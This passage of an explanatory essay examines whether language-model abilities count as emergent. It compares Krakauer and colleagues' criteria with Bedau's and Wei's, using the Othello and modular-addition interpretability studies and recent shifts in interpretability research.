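They also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, complex behaviour comes from many simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules, as when water molecules form a whirlpool. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in a great deal of structure from a complex environment. A whirlpool forms without anyone adjusting individual molecules, but training adjusts every weight in a language model and might simply write the desired behaviour into the network piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that outward behaviour is never sufficient evidence of emergence in a knowledge-in system, and that researchers also have to examine the mechanism.

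This also gives them a reply to the argument that a sudden jump in performance shows emergence. A half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop. Its performance then jumps from zero to perfect, but nobody would call the program's function emergent.

They find the evidence from language models suggestive but incomplete for sudden gains, for abilities that nobody trained the model to have, and for internal models of the world. They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems with little effort. For example, a physicist who knows the inverse-square law for gravity can apply it to electricity and sound. They regard this kind of intelligence as unproven in language models. A long list of solved problems would not by itself change that, because their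 criterion concerns how a system solves problems.

### Othello and modular addition

The strongest case that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The network received only lists of legal moves, such as "D3, C5, F6", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict which moves could come next.

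The board position is a natural coarse-grained variable here because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. Li and colleagues found that a probe could read the state of each square from the network's hidden states. When they altered the hidden states so that a disc appeared to have the other colour, the predicted moves generally changed to match the altered board.

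Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless consider the evidence for a causal role weak, and the parasite features discussed earlier are a reason to be careful with interventions that rely on a fitted probe. They also cite a later analysis that describes the network's method as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each apply to a few squares in particular circumstances. This objection concerns how the network works out the board position and leaves open whether the network then uses it. The position could be a compact summary of what determines the next move even if the network needs thousands of rules to keep it up to date. But an effective theory also has to predict how its variables change, and the Othello network may have no compact way to do that.

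Modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 9 + 5 gives 2, passes the test more clearly. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method from the weights. The network turns each number a into the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 360/113 degrees. It then combines the waves of its two inputs according to a rule from school trigonometry:

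cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

This and the matching rule for sines let it give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One wave is not enough in practice. If w is 360/113 degrees, an answer that is too high by 1 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. The network in the study therefore adds up the scores from a handful of waves. With a second wave that turns 41 times as fast, the right answer scores 2 and the answer that is too high by 1 scores only 0.35. An answer that is too high by 11 still scores 1.82, but more waves widen the gap between it and the right answer.

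The network might have to add any of 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers, and the same few waves give the answer for all of them. The waves also screen off detail, because 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 lead to the same combined waves and it no longer matters which pair the network received. The researchers could remove other wave components without harming the network's performance. This description meets the conditions of compression and of novel bases, and it fits Billa's finding that the hidden states for modular arithmetic shrink to about two effective dimensions in models of every size.

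The same network also shows that a sudden gain in performance can follow gradual internal change. It answered the training examples perfectly long before it could answer new ones, and its success on new ones then came suddenly, a pattern researchers call grokking. But as Billa notes, Nanda and colleagues found internal measures, including the strength of the waves, that showed progress before the network could generalise, so the new organisation was forming gradually while the score on new examples stayed flat.

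This network learned only one task. The most similar finding in language models is the helix that some use for ordinary addition. It is a good candidate for a coarse-grained variable because interventions suggest that the models use it. The direction that encodes the hidden context in Zeng and Wang's task is a weaker candidate because knowing its value was not enough to predict the answer.

### How the senses conflict

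A compact description of a network's method supports emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. It also counts against weak emergence in Bedau's sense, which requires that nobody can derive the behaviour without simulating the process. Anyone who knows the trigonometric method can work out the network's answer to 100 + 50 without running it, so the ability is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition.

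| Case | Sudden gain | Weakly emergent (Bedau) | Emergent for Krakauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition in the small network | Yes, during training | No | Yes |
| Exact wording of a long answer drawn at random | No | Probably | No |
| The network with two weights | Yes, during training | No | No |

The conflict is only partial, because Bedau asks for a derivation from the small-scale facts. Nanda and colleagues provide one by reading the trigonometric method off the weights. But suppose psychologists found a few variables that predicted a model's answers very well, and knew this only from watching the model. Bedau does not accept generalisations from past runs as derivations, so the ability could still be weakly emergent. If the variables also corresponded to something in the network that screened off its details, the ability would meet Krakauer and colleagues' definition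 as well. Such cases would also fit the definition in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*. They are probably temporary, since explaining why the variables work could supply the missing derivation.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if researchers failed to predict it from smaller models. But for Krakauer and colleagues, emergence makes prediction easier, as when engineers build bridges without using quantum mechanics. Someone who calls a model's abilities emergent may therefore mean either that we cannot predict them or that we have found an unusually good way to predict them.

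### Whether anyone can find such descriptions in large models

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes an attempt by the Alignment Research Center to understand some very small networks completely. The largest network its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully. Their standard for understanding is stricter than usual, and Hilton does not think earlier research on modular addition has brought the field close to meeting it for these networks.

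Anthropic's interpretability team had the same ambition for language models. It wanted to understand a network's mechanisms fully by dividing the network into interpretable components and working out how they interact. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models do "at different levels of abstraction". The priorities shifted partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly for practical reasons, such as the need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

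Language models may still have coarse-grained variables. An effective theory leaves out detail on purpose, and physicists had a good theory of gases without tracking a single molecule. Searching for descriptions at other levels of abstraction may even be a better way to find emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense than compiling a complete inventory. However, researchers have to show that what they leave out does not matter, which is hard if they know little about it. Krakauer and colleagues quote a 2025 remark by Lindsey and colleagues that describing a model's mechanisms seems to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph, even for simple prompts. If that remains true at every level of description, the abilities in question are not emergent by Krakauer and colleagues' standard.

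Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that earlier networks seemed tangled mostly because of fixable design flaws. Even if this is right, clear neurons are not yet coarse-grained variables. A list of a million clearly labelled neurons is easier to read than a list of a million numbers, but it is just as long. Clear neurons would help most if researchers could use them to find a few variables that summarise what large groups of neurons do.

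### Whether the standard is too strict

One could object that hardly anything a trained network does could meet this standard. Krakauer and colleagues write that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it into the system, and training produces everything a language model can do. The survey adopts their criterion but describes it as a high bar, and says that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested against it. A definition that excludes nearly everything people call emergent may seem to describe something else.

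Krakauer and colleagues can answer that training does not rule emergence out. Their examples of knowledge-in emergence include ant trails and flocking birds, which a few variables can describe even though evolution shaped every ant and bird. They are also prepared to call a system emergent if it meets at least one of their five conditions. If an ability has not been tested, nobody is yet justified in calling it emergent. The survey finds that interpretability research is starting to supply the evidence for a handful of abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets a similar standard: a claim of emergence should rest on interventions such as ablation and patching, and should hold when the metric and prompt are changed.

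This answer is persuasive for language models, but it makes the standard rather lenient for other systems. A pocket calculator also has internal variables that screen off detail, since one can predict its answers from the digits it stores without knowing the voltage in each transistor. Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems need such variables, and explain that people rarely call these systems emergent because the variables were put there by design, so whether a system counts as emergent depends partly on its history.

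The condition about design has an odd consequence. An engineer who knows the trigonometric method could write the weights for modular addition by hand and arrive at exactly the network that training produced. The two networks would have the same hidden states and coarse-grained variables, but only the trained one would have an emergent ability. If emergence is supposed to be a fact about how a network works, it should not depend on how the weights were chosen. It is more consistent to drop the condition and accept that calculators qualify too. "Emergent" would then mean that a system has a good coarse-grained description, which is useful to know about a language model but no longer distinguishes it from ordinary machines.
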